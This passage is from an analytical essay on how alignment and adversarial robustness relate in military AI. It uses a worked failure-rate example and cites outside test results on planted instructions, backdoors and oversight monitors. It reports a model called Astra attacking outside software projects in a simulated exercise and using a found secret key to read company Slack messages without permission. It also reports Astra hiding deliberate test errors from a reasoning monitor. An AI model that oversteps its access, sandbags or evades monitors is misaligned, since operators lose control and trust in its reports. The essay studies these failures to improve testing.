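Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing emails, which trick people into opening harmful links, to explain the limits of testing a model alone. The email may look like any other office message, because the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

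The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads a forged cargo record. The record contains no hidden instructions, and even a perfectly aligned model would pass on the false information. To catch the forgery, someone has to compare the record with a source the adversary doesn't control.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the surrounding system. Resistance to planted instructions seems to need both kinds, since in the tests described earlier it varied with both the model and the setting.

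OpenAI can't reproduce a classified military network in its laboratory, and an army usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so each can test only part of the system. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers have little incentive to search hard for dangers they can't fix, because if they found any, they would have to admit that they were releasing the model anyway. They recommend that outside groups lead such tests.

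### Four combinations of alignment and robustness

An invented example shows why one good quality doesn't guarantee the other. Suppose an AI system recommends targets to a commander. If it is aligned, it recommends a target the commander would not want in 0.1% of cases. If it is misaligned, it does so in 5%. Attacks succeed 1% of the time if the system is robust and 50% of the time if it is vulnerable. Write m for the failure rate without an attack, v for the success rate of attacks, and a for the share of cases in which someone attacks. If the two causes of failure are independent, the total failure rate is

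1 − (1 − m) × (1 − a × v)

| System | How it behaves | Failures with no attacks | Failures if every case is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and robust | Ranks targets as the commander would and ignores planted instructions | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Aligned but vulnerable | Ranks targets as the commander would until a planted instruction changes the list | 0.1% | 50% |
| Misaligned but robust | Prefers targets that are easy to confirm to more important ones, but ignores planted instructions | 5% | 6% |
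| Misaligned and vulnerable | Prefers easily confirmed targets and also obeys planted instructions | 5% | 52.5% |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that prefers easily confirmed targets. This preference could arise if trainers accidentally rewarded the system for confirmed targets and not for important ones.

A test without an attacker can't distinguish the two aligned systems, since both fail in 0.1% of cases. If developers relied on that figure, they would underestimate the vulnerable system's failure rate under attack by a factor of 500, which is the error the charge describes. A red team that counted only successful attacks would make the opposite error and prefer the misaligned but robust system, which fails 50 times as often as the aligned but vulnerable one when nobody attacks.

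Which of those two systems fails less often depends on how often someone attacks (a). The aligned but vulnerable system fails less often when a is below 10%, the misaligned but robust one fails less often when a is above 10%, and their failure rates are equal at 10%. The comparison treats all failures as equally harmful, so it understates the danger from an attacker who saves one attack for the moment when it would do the most harm.

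Some researchers would object that a system isn't aligned if a planted sentence can make it work against its operator. Carlini and colleagues' phrase "adversarially aligned" suggests a similar view. If robustness is part of alignment, a test without an attacker measures alignment only under easy conditions. The dispute is partly about how to define alignment, and such a test misses the same failures under either definition.

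### How alignment and robustness affect each other

In practice, alignment and robustness can affect each other, though the formula assumes they are independent. An opponent can exploit misalignment. An enemy who learns that a system prefers easily confirmed targets can draw fire away from their missile launchers by parking old trucks in the open, without planting text or painting a pattern. In another example, from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a system rewarded in training for following existing doctrine may do badly against irregular tactics. An opponent who knew this could deliberately use such tactics.

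A test by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI describes in the Astra card, suggests a more worrying opening for an adversary. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. An adversary who deleted that restriction from an agent's instructions might therefore make such attacks 30 times as likely without telling the agent to do anything wrong. This is an inference, since the institute did not test tampering. Astra also often considered that its environment might be simulated, and it may behave differently in a real one.

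Attacks can also cause misalignment. An adversary who tampers with training can produce emergent misalignment or plant a backdoor like those in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment. The altered model might still pass the developer's ordinary alignment tests.

On the other hand, better alignment may make a model more robust. A model that keeps to its user's purpose is less likely to follow an order in a stranger's email. Astra did better than Sol both in tests of unprompted misconduct and in tests with planted instructions, which fits this idea. But OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once, so the comparison doesn't show that one improvement caused the other. Training a model to follow instructions closely could make it less robust if it can't tell whose instructions they are.

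Some defences work against both kinds of failure. OpenAI's monitoring system checks for actions outside the user's instructions, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere without permission. Detection doesn't depend on whether an attacker or a flaw in the model caused the action. However, the system runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

A skilled model may also hide what it does from a monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI gave the order itself, and Astra rarely obeys planted instructions. But an attacker who got Astra to obey such an order could use the same ability to conceal the attack.

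### Do security analysts neglect failures without an enemy?

Security analysts could make the reverse mistake by looking for an enemy behind every failure and neglecting failures that no enemy caused. US law defines counter-AI to include only deliberate acts, so an office that worked from that definition alone would have no reason to study systems that fail on their own.

Analysts who write about military AI more broadly don't seem to make this mistake. Scharre's CNAS essay discusses failures with and without an enemy. Without one, an AI system may still invent facts, flatter its users or have hidden biases. For example, it might pass on only the intelligence that confirms what analysts already believe about an enemy. Enemies can also poison data, insert backdoors, plant instructions and leave false information for an AI system to find. Scharre also takes seriously the possibility that a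 very capable system might secretly work against its own operators, which he calls a new kind of insider threat. Armed forces already screen and monitor staff because any of them might be a spy, so the comparison puts misalignment in terms that security officers know.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also cover both attacks and misalignment, and recommend different remedies for each. They recommend automated tools that find and repair compromised systems, and a secure data centre for running and adapting models, to counter attacks. They recommend better automated oversight and realistic exercises on simulated "military ranges" to counter misalignment. The secure data centre alone would protect a misaligned model from interference without correcting the misalignment.

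Failures without an enemy deserve this attention because they happen in ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra take the next step in 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had earlier given to AI agents. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misconduct. In one, the user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra found a secret access key in a running program and used it to read the company's Slack messages without asking. At the overall rate of 0.063%, an organisation with a million such tasks would have about 630 serious cases without any attack. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI simulated only one step of each task and relied on another model's judgment.

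### The version of the charge that holds

Not all alignment researchers assume a benign environment. Some were building games with enemies in 2017, and the largest developers now pay outsiders to attack their models. OpenAI trains its models to resist planted instructions as part of alignment. It also warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere, so it is not presenting those tests as proof that a model can withstand an enemy.

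The narrower criticism that most published alignment tests still leave out the attacker holds up better. Those that include an attacker mostly concern users who want forbidden help or outsiders who plant text for the model to read. OpenAI's public report on its most capable released model includes no test in which the adversary is a state that wants one customer's system to fail on a particular day, has months to prepare, and can tamper with training data or recruit an insider. Developers may run such tests in secret. If they don't, good alignment results could give an army more confidence in a system than the evidence justifies.

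Alignment researchers can't close this gap alone. A developer could plant a backdoor in a copy of its own model and check whether its usual alignment tests find it. An army that buys the model would have to test the rest of the system, including the documents it reads, its permissions and the staff who check its work. Neither test would replace existing alignment tests, because a system that resists every attack can still pursue the wrong goal.
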